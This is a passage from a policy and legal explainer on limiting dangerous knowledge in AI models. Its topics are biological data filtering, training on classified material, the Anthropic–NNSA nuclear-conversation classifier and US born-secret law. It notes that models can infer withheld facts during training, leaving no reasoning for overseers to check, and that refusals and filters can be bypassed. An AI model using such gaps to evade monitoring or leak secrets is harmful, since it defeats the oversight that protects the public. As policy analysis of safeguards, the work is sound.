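The model seems to have made these inferences during training, not while answering. When the researchers put up to 200 of the city statements into the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the places, though they didn't let it reason step by step, which current models do routinely. This matters for oversight because a developer can check a model's written reasoning for signs of a dangerous conclusion, but an inference made during training produces no written reasoning.

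This does not show that such inference would defeat a real filter. Ordinary training data contains far more distracting material than the city statements did, but also more varied hints. The researchers concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning needed to infer real dangerous knowledge.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. It also cites research in which models correctly described the behaviour they were being trained to display. Neither result involved a deleted hazardous fact.

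The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* provide indirect evidence that models of the size tested don't reconstruct much of the missing biology from the remaining data. If they had, they should have beaten chance on the harder test, and they didn't. This is weaker evidence about today's leading models, which can reason at length and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. A developer who filters the training data for such a model should test whether it can derive the missing facts as well as whether it can recall them.

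### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some AI models learn from gene or protein sequences instead of prose. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules, and developers typically release them with open weights. Two developers have left out viral data as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, which models proteins, excludes a large set of viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded kinds of virus.

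To measure the effect properly, a developer needs the same model trained with and without the data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs at five sizes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses, especially the larger models, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, most of which has peaceful uses, rather than the ability to cause harm.

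However, both this study and a GovAI case study of Evo 2, described in *Five Things* (2026), found that further training can undo such exclusions. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may also be necessary.

### Tiered access to biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose to control biological data by sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level would hold the vast majority of the data and have no restrictions. Higher levels would hold data that could teach a model progressively more about what makes viruses dangerous to animals and people. The controls would tighten with each level, starting with records of who uses the data, then adding identity checks, and then approval of each use.

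At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to it, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but nobody has yet shown that it works for training large AI models.

The rules would apply only to newly created data, and they would cover companies as well as scientists with government grants. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and a right to appeal.

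The plan assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability in order to acquire it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may be wrong, because some models already make useful predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, without measurements of how the viruses behave. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for the assumption, since their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on it and didn't readily generalise from other families. (Maiwald is also an author of the proposal.)

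Controlling training data has considerable support among scientists. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science*, cites an appeal to prevent misuse of biological AI. More than 100 researchers endorsed the appeal after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Euronews (2026) reports that supporters of data controls include researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Fordham and Stanford. In a memo, EBRC (2026), a US research consortium for engineering biology, calls for federal infrastructure to manage data access. It warns that records that carry little risk separately can reveal something about a pathogen when combined, so a large shared database of such records needs tiered access.

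NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports tiered access to both data and software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set access to each tool by its level of risk, so a developer could offer a powerful model to approved laboratories without publishing its weights. NTI's Jaime Yassif considers it unresolved how broad controls on data must be, and whether covering only human pathogens would be enough. Broader controls would burden many more scientists who do not work with dangerous viruses.

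Controls on new data also can't withdraw data that is already public, and scientists in a country without such rules could publish similar data freely. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

The main objection is that the controls would burden ordinary research. Bloomfield and colleagues take this seriously, because the US National Institutes of Health already restricts access to human genetic data and its committees can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some of the decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent these problems. Small laboratories would still have more paperwork, and secure computing on the scale that AI needs is expensive, so the proposal asks Congress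 to help pay for it.

Delays in getting data would matter most during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, notes that scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Companies were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant this one would be, and an expert panel might not have met yet. Lifting the restrictions automatically for any newly discovered human virus would avoid the wait, but it would also release the data before anybody knew how dangerous the virus was.

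## What becomes reachable when a model is trained on classified material?

Filtering training data works poorly for classified information, which a government has formally ordered to be kept secret, because developers without security clearance can't know what to remove. The United States has three main classification levels (confidential, secret and top secret), and people may see a classified document only if they have clearance for its level and need it for their work. Classified documents can reach a language model when a crawler picks up a leak from the web, when an agency deliberately trains the model on them, or when software gives the model classified files while it answers a question.

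### Leaks, secure training and lookup

If somebody posts a classified report online, a developer's crawler may copy it along with billions of ordinary pages, and the developer may never notice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warns organisations not to assume that web-scale collections are clean. The warning mainly concerns false or malicious data, but it applies equally to leaked secrets. If the model memorises the report, anybody who can use the chatbot might get part of it. The chatbot's refusals and filters might stop them, but the developer can't design these to protect a secret it doesn't know it has.

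While a classified report is still online, a model trained on it adds little, because people can read the original. The model matters more once the government has had the report taken down, because it retains whatever it memorised.

When an agency deliberately trains a model on classified files, it takes a copy of a finished model into a secure facility and continues the training there. The public can't query this copy. Only the facility's cleared users and anyone who steals the weights could get the information. Locked buildings, isolated networks and background checks keep outsiders away, but they don't limit what each cleared user can get from the model.

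Lookup is the same retrieval-augmented generation that produces the AI answers on search pages, except that the software searches a library of classified documents instead of the web. Users can reach whatever the software lets them search. The model learns nothing from the documents, because its weights don't change.

A model used to look up classified material can be trained on it by accident if the system keeps learning from what people type. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the US government, issued guidance on this in March 2026. ISOO (2026) calls systems that may learn from use "open" and systems that change only when an administrator changes them "closed" ("open" here does not refer to open weights). The office forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system that is connected to the internet or otherwise not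 accredited to hold it. It sets no separate rule for training and tells agencies to apply the existing rules on access and safeguarding.

### What a model memorises

A model memorises training text when it stores the text closely enough to reproduce it. Whether it memorises a leaked document depends heavily on how often it was trained on that document.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models in pairs. Both models in a pair learned from the same English text, but one also saw extra material, including book passages and biographies. The researchers randomly chose which passages to insert and how many times each would appear (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). This let them separate the effect of repetition from other reasons a model might remember a sentence, such as the sentence being very simple. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion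 or 500 billion tokens.

A model memorised a passage better when the passage appeared more often relative to the size of the whole collection. A password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller collection than in the larger one. A model could also forget a passage it saw only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive text in a larger collection and to place it early.

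A model may see text from a leaked secret document many times, including late in training. Newspapers quote the most striking sentences, forums repeat them, and other sites copy the whole file. Developers usually remove duplicate pages, but that doesn't remove a quotation that appears in many different articles. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a widely quoted sentence than an appendix that few people read.

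There is also a limit to how much a model can memorise in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers counted how many bits of each sequence the model had stored, and gave it larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold:

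70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 billion bytes, or 31.5 gigabytes

For comparison, Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes of text. That looks low, since at about four characters per token it would be nearer 60 terabytes. Even on the smaller figure, 31.5 gigabytes is less than half of one per cent of the text. Ordinary prose compresses well, so the model could hold several times that share, but most of its training text still would not fit.

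The 31.5 gigabytes is a rough figure. The largest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating 3,500-fold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the estimate alongside an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which would give 17.5 gigabytes.

Because of this limit, a model can't retain most of its training text, but it could still retain a particular secret. A 20-page report with 3,000 characters per page takes up about 60 kilobytes, so 31.5 gigabytes would hold more than 500,000 such reports. A secret can also be a single name or number, which takes up almost no space.

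Morris and colleagues trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. Models with enough training data could reproduce passages from that text hardly more often than similar passages they had not seen. A model is therefore unlikely to repeat word for word an ordinary paragraph that appears once in a huge collection. A famous leak may appear many times, though, and a model might also infer a secret without having memorised it, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

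It is also hard to find out after training whether the data included leaked material. Morris and colleagues predict that, for most modern models, a standard statistical test can't show whether an average passage was in the training data. A government that suspects a leak might have to ask the developer to search the data, and would then have to reveal what to search for.

### Need to know

Intelligence agencies limit the damage from any one spy or careless employee through compartmentalization, which means letting people see only what their jobs require. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for AI systems. An analyst who works on Iraq should not see secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. Raymond said compartmentalization would be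 lost if the agency trained a model on all its files and gave every analyst access, because the Iraq specialist could then ask the model about China.

An agency can restrict who opens each folder in a filing system, but it can't restrict access to the facts a model learns in training this way, because the model uses the same weights for every user and the weights don't record which document a fact came from. The agency could train the model to refuse questions outside each user's field, but refusals sometimes fail, and an insider may have years to keep trying.

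The agency could instead train a separate model for each set of permissions. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access. The agency would need models only for the combinations that occurred in practice, but it would have to retrain each model whenever somebody withdrew or reclassified a document. Anthropic's experimental method of confining each subject to a removable part of the model might reduce the training required. But its experiments separated broad subjects, and files from different compartments may discuss the same people and places.

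Document lookup avoids most of this difficulty. In German's example, the Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of recent intelligence reports that she has permission to read and sends the relevant details to a commercial model on a secure server. The model writes the answer, after which the system can delete the question and the reply. If she asks about Chinese agents, the system finds nothing, because her library holds no such reports and the model was never trained on any. An administrator can end her access at once by revoking her permissions, without changing the model.

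This works only if the software checks her permissions before giving the model the documents. A system that gives the model every document and instructs it to withhold some relies on the model's refusals again.

Lookup also makes it easier to classify an answer. NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so an answer based on two secret reports would be secret. But if training data counts as input, every answer from a model trained on top-secret files would be top secret, even a spelling correction, and staff could share very little of its output with colleagues who have lower clearances.

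Lookup also depends on correct markings. If somebody labels a top-secret report as secret, the system will show it to people who aren't cleared to see it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo that blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". The Pentagon's pilot programme will use AI to help manage classification, which might correct many old mistakes but could also repeat a new one across thousands of documents.

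A check on each document also won't catch a secret that emerges only when the model combines several of them.

Finally, a model that looks things up can use only the passages its search finds, so it can't absorb patterns from a hundred thousand reports the way a trained model might. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German that agencies face "kind of a Catch-22", because a model given enough data to do its job also contains too much information.

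### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, language models had until then read classified files without being trained on them, for example when analysing targets in Iran. The new training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights. The likely attraction, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, is that such a model could answer in more detail when a situation resembles a past one that never became public.

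The official described several safeguards. The training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

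These measures mainly keep secrets from the public and from the companies. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the greater danger was exposure inside the government. If the whole department used the same model, people in one part could get information from another part that they were not cleared to see.

Research on memorisation gives some reason to take this risk seriously. Wei and colleagues advise developers to dilute sensitive text and put it early in training. The Pentagon would be doing the opposite, training the model last on a classified collection that is small compared with the web. Wei and colleagues inserted text during the main training, so their results don't show how large the risk would be here. But the Pentagon would presumably want the model to retain much of the classified material.

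The NSA guidance describes one technical remedy, differential privacy, in which the trainer adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no single record can have much influence on the result. The noise also makes the model somewhat less accurate. Differential privacy could suit an agency that wants a model to learn general patterns, such as what a damaged runway looks like from above, but not one that wants the model to recall a particular report, because the noise prevents that.

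A simpler remedy is to train each model only on files that all its users may read. That would address most of Mehta's concern, but the model would be less able to connect information from across the department, which is part of its appeal.

Since March, the Pentagon has put many more models on its classified networks. On May 1, it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and four other companies, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September, about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to a senior official (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

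Both journalists describe deploying models on classified networks, but neither reports that anyone has begun training on classified data. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, including one contract that covers OpenAI's work on classified networks, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* doesn't report any such training either. The lack of reports is weak evidence that training hasn't started, because many of the documents were heavily redacted and the Pentagon could keep such a project secret.

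The facilities for training models on classified material are growing. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run an AI cloud inside accredited secure data centres for US intelligence and defence. On June 30, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced the first cloud system authorised across the agency for secret Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear-weapons information. The system will also support NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The announcement doesn't mention training language models on nuclear secrets, and a secure cloud can host lookup just as well as training.

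The break with Anthropic also shows a practical advantage of lookup. An agency that keeps its secrets in a library can connect the library to a new company's model. If it had trained Claude on those secrets, it would have had to repeat the training with the replacement and guard or destroy the old weights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the leading AI company changes every month, "maybe every week". If he is even roughly right, any model the Pentagon trains on its secrets will soon be outdated.

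### Checking for secrets that a developer may not see

An AI company wants to know whether its chatbot gives away dangerous information about nuclear weapons, but most of its staff aren't allowed to know which facts are dangerous. Anthropic and NNSA have published an account of how they dealt with this.

From April 2024, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Cleared testers can compare an answer with the secret facts, which Anthropic can't do. The company did not disclose the results, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever produced anything classified.

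After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations the way a spam filter labels email.

NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so the two then tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic started from examples that NNSA supplied and generated a set of test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

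In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 21, 2025.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all be harmful prompts it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a hundred would still label all 80 correctly about 45% of the time.

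As with data filters, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 in a million conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous (both figures are invented), a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic considers the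 classifier's real-world performance good but has not published error rates for real traffic.

The classifier recognises what a conversation is about. It has no list of secrets to compare Claude's answers with, so a leaked fact on another subject, such as the name of a secret agent, would not trigger it. To find out what a model has memorised, a developer still needs people with security clearances to question each new model.

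Other developers can copy the arrangement, and Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. For an open-weight model, they could copy the testing before release but not the monitoring. The arrangement also requires the company and the government to be willing to work together. Engadget reports that President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

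## When does secrecy law apply to a model or its answers?

In the United States, whether secrecy law applies to a chatbot's answer depends on the kind of information in it. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information about nuclear weapons is secret from its creation, whoever produces it. A chatbot could therefore in principle produce a secret that nobody gave it. If NNSA's testers found a nuclear secret in one of Claude's answers, this would raise the question of whether Anthropic had broken the law.

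### Secrets that an official has to make

The U.S. Code defines classified information as information that an official has determined, under an executive order, to need protection "and that is so designated". Similarly, the Atomic Energy Act's term for ordinary military secrets, "defense information", covers categories "determined by any Government agency authorized to classify information".

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A discovery that a biologist makes about a virus in a private laboratory, with private money, is therefore not classified, however dangerous it may be.

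Under the same order, leaked information stays classified. If a newspaper prints a secret report, the report stays classified however many people read it, and so does any part of it that a language model memorises.

Prosecutors mainly use the Espionage Act of 1917 against people who leak secrets. The Act is older than the modern classification system, and most of it protects information about national defence, whether or not it is classified. Its most familiar provisions make it a crime to wilfully pass such information to anyone with no right to receive it. When someone leaks information rather than a document, the prosecutor must also show that the leaker had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

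Prosecutors often use espionage law even when the secret is nuclear, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous AI. It cites the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 and charged with espionage for passing Israel documents that included nuclear-weapons information. Trials under espionage or nuclear secrecy law are rare, partly because the evidence might reveal more secrets, so judges have had few chances to interpret these laws.

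Under a 1945 ruling, a chatbot's summary of public web pages probably isn't espionage. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine sent Germany reports on the American aviation industry that he had compiled from magazines, catalogues, correspondence and conversations. Although he had done a good deal of synthesis for a foreign power, a federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction because he had used information that anyone could lawfully obtain.

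### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts when the collection reveals a connection that deserves protection and that the separate facts do not reveal. For example, if twelve government officials book ordinary trips to the same small town, each booking is unclassified. But a list of all twelve might reveal a secret negotiation, so an official could classify the list.

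This rule matters most for models used inside the government. An analyst can ask a chatbot to summarise a thousand unclassified files, and the summary may be a compilation that ought to be secret, even though none of the files carried a warning. If the agency's written guidance lists that combination as secret, the analyst has to mark the summary as secret. Otherwise, the analyst has to notice the problem and ask someone with the authority to decide.

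The rule has little effect outside the government. GAO found that chatbots could assemble public information into attack plans within hours, but a private person who obtained the same plans would not hold classified information, because the government would not own or control those plans.

### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act creates a separate category, Restricted Data. The definition on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page begins with "all data concerning design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covers data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

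People call such information "born secret" because the definition covers "all" data of this kind. It applies regardless of who produced the data, whether that person had ever seen a secret document, or whether any official knows the data exists, so a student working alone in a library can produce Restricted Data.

Only the government can remove data from the Restricted Data category. The U.S. Code requires the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role here now belongs to the Department of Energy, to declassify whatever "can be published without undue risk" to the country's defence and security. Data stays in the category even if it leaks, and however old it is. Many ordinary secrets lose their protection automatically after 25 years. But under the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), the Secretary of Energy must check the department's national-security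 documents for Restricted Data before releasing them, and may not use automatic declassification where it could release such data.

Breaking these rules can be a serious crime. The main offence in the U.S. Code applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to any person. The maximum sentence depends on the offender's state of mind. The U.S. Code adds a minor offence for government employees and contractors, past or present, which requires no thought of harming anyone:

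| Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | "with intent to injure the United States" or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating | "with reason to believe such data will be utilized" against the United States or for a foreign nation's benefit | Ten years in prison |
| Acquiring | The same intent as in the first row | Life in prison |
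| Communicating, by a government employee or contractor | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is not authorised | Fine of $12,500 |

Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can go to court when somebody "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation, so the government can act before a crime occurs. The judge may grant "a permanent or temporary injunction, restraining order, or other order". These provisions leave other laws in force, so a person who leaks nuclear secrets can also face charges under the Espionage Act.

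The born-secret rule has no equivalent for biology or chemistry. If a chatbot works out from public papers how to make a virus more dangerous, the answer isn't secret under US law unless an official with the power to classify it does so. The rule therefore covers only a small part of the weapons information that worries AI developers.

### The Progressive case

The government has asked a court to enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher, and the case shows how the rule might apply to a chatbot.

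In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and used information he had collected publicly. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

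On February 27, the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later, the department's lawyer called to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States. The next day, an official met the magazine's staff and offered to help rewrite the parts in question so that the rest could be published. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8.

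The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that much of it was not and that nobody had published the core of the article before. It also argued that the article would be dangerous even if each fact had already appeared somewhere, because it set out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the material, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, did not allow the government to stop publication based on a guess.

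Warren (1979), the federal district judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, ruled for the government. After reading many sworn statements from experts who contradicted one another, he decided that Morland's article contained important concepts that were not public. Even where the information was public, he thought that Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

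Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", which in discussions of AI would now be called uplift. He had only the experts' opinions to go on, with no experiment or measurement. He also argued that the information could not be easy to get, because only five countries had the bomb after 26 years. That is not very convincing, because by his own account the other countries might have lacked the industry rather than the information.

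American courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the history was years old, the government had given no convincing reason why it would damage security, and no specific statute forbade its publication. He compared Morland's article to information about wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had once given as an example of what a government could keep out of print. In the end he reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe a freedom that a later court could restore, whereas a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

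The judge was plainly uneasy about issuing the injunction. Before doing so, he offered both sides mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The offer did not lead to a settlement, and the injunction took effect.

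The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. Mark and Scher recount that the government gave up after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing the information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the case on October 1. The magazine published the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

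No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court might have ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment if the government had not dropped the case. Warren's decision is a preliminary ruling by one district judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

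### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that secrecy law could apply to a model's answers. In their view, a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. They see "a high chance" of liability in that case. The government could subpoena a developer to find out what its model outputs, and could seek an injunction. They compare current models to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information, and whose work the government classified.

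Secrecy law might apply more broadly to open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. Anyone can remove such filters from an open-weight model. If nuclear secrets are embedded in its weights and the public can extract them, the weights themselves might be born secret, or at least the ones that hold the information. The developer would then have committed an offence by publishing them, if it had the required state of mind.

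The definition of Restricted Data supports the first part of this argument, because it covers information regardless of where it came from. A correct guess about a weapon's design falls under the definition just as a leaked blueprint does. For ordinary secrets, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot memorised a fact, assembled it, inferred it or guessed it, because information that never came from the government usually isn't classified.

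*Progressive* supports the argument less than Zhang and Henderson suggest. They describe Morland's information as publicly available and his contribution as synthesis, but Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that he could not find in public sources. He therefore did not have to decide whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, and nobody has decided it since. That question would arise for a chatbot trained only on public text, unless it had also inferred something new.

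### Who communicates, and what?

The offence applies to "whoever" communicates Restricted Data. A computer program isn't a person in law, so a court would have to decide whether a developer communicates by running one, and it could reasonably decide either way. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating, and a company that sells answers to the public is doing something similar. But unlike a magazine editor, a developer hasn't seen the answer, which doesn't exist until a user asks for it. A telephone company doesn't know what its customers say either, but the customers supply the words, while a chatbot's words come from a system that the developer built and trained.

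Publishing open weights is a deliberate act, so there is less doubt that the developer has communicated something. The harder question is whether a file of numbers is Restricted Data. The statute covers any "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument" or information that incorporates such data. Congress passed the law in 1954, so "model" presumably means a physical one. If an AI model has memorised a secret paragraph and repeats it in response to a simple question, its weights are much like a document in an unusual format.

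The comparison fails if the model has to work out the secret from ordinary physics. A good physicist might be able to do the same with a shelf of textbooks, and nobody thinks this makes the textbooks secret. If the ability to derive Restricted Data were enough for secrecy law to apply, every sufficiently capable open-weight model would be illegal to publish, whatever its training data. Congress could pass such a law, but it is hard to believe it did so in 1954. Zhang and Henderson's argument is therefore much stronger for memorised secrets than for inferred ones. They themselves say that AI systems capable of scientific research raise the question of when a synthesis becomes "born classified".

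Their suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret would also be hard to apply, because a model's weights aren't labeled with the facts they hold.

### What the developer had reason to believe

Almost no developer intends to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the lesser standard, "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson think this standard would not be hard to meet. On their reading, once Warren found the information harmful, he assumed the magazine had reason to believe it was. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people make nuclear and other weapons, and that a prosecutor could use those warnings against the companies.

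However, officials had told the magazine's editors twice, by telephone and in person, that this particular article contained Restricted Data and would help other countries. A company that says future models "might pose real risks" has admitted something far vaguer. The statute also requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the country or help another one, and on a natural reading that means more than a possibility. A developer that had received no specific warning would have a good defence to a criminal charge, though Warren's loose reading leaves some risk.

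If, however, NNSA told a company that its chatbot was giving out Restricted Data and the company left the chatbot running, it would be in much the same position as the magazine. This discourages companies from asking for government testing, because they may acquire knowledge that a prosecutor can later use, while a company that never asks can plead ignorance. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government issue clear thresholds and guidance on testing, and give smaller developers a proper way to consult it, since informal conversations work only for a few large companies. A promise not to prosecute developers who report a problem and fix it promptly would also help.

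An injunction is easier to get than a conviction. The government needs to show only that somebody is about to violate the Act, and Warren found that publication "would likely constitute a violation". A judge could therefore block a model's release even if its developer had a good defence against a criminal charge.

### The First Amendment

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the text people produce with a chatbot, as an amplified form of human speech. They reason partly that the Supreme Court has also protected people's right to receive speech, even from a foreign propagandist. They think the amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because people don't discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of parameters, and the weights instruct a machine. A federal appeals court declined to treat that kind of code as speech in a case about encryption software. Neither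 question of protection is settled, and the encryption ruling isn't binding.

If Mark and Scher are right, the Atomic Energy Act applies more naturally to a chatbot's answer than to a file of weights, but the First Amendment also gives the answer more protection. To stop protected speech in advance, the government has to show that the speech "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Detailed weapon designs might meet that test, but a vague or partly wrong answer would not. Mark and Scher see no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, however grave.

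The scope of the restriction would probably matter too. In 1979, the government wanted to delete only certain technical passages. A company that hosts its own chatbot can similarly block answers on a narrow subject. Removing specific information from an open-weight model is much harder, so an order against releasing one would also keep its harmless uses, such as translation, from the public. A judge who thought the weights were speech might find such an order far too broad. The developer could offer to retrain the model on filtered data, but that might cost many millions of dollars.

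An injunction is also useful only until the secret gets out. A single letter in another newspaper made Warren's order pointless. For an open-weight model, the government would have to act before the release and persuade a judge to restrain a model that nobody outside the company had used.

### Three developers compared

Imagine three companies whose chatbots give the same secret answer. One trained its model only on lawfully public text. Another took in a leaked file without noticing, somewhere among billions of web pages. The last obtained secret files without permission and trained on them deliberately. The table shows what each might have to answer for:

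| Training data | If the answer is an ordinary secret | If the answer is Restricted Data | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
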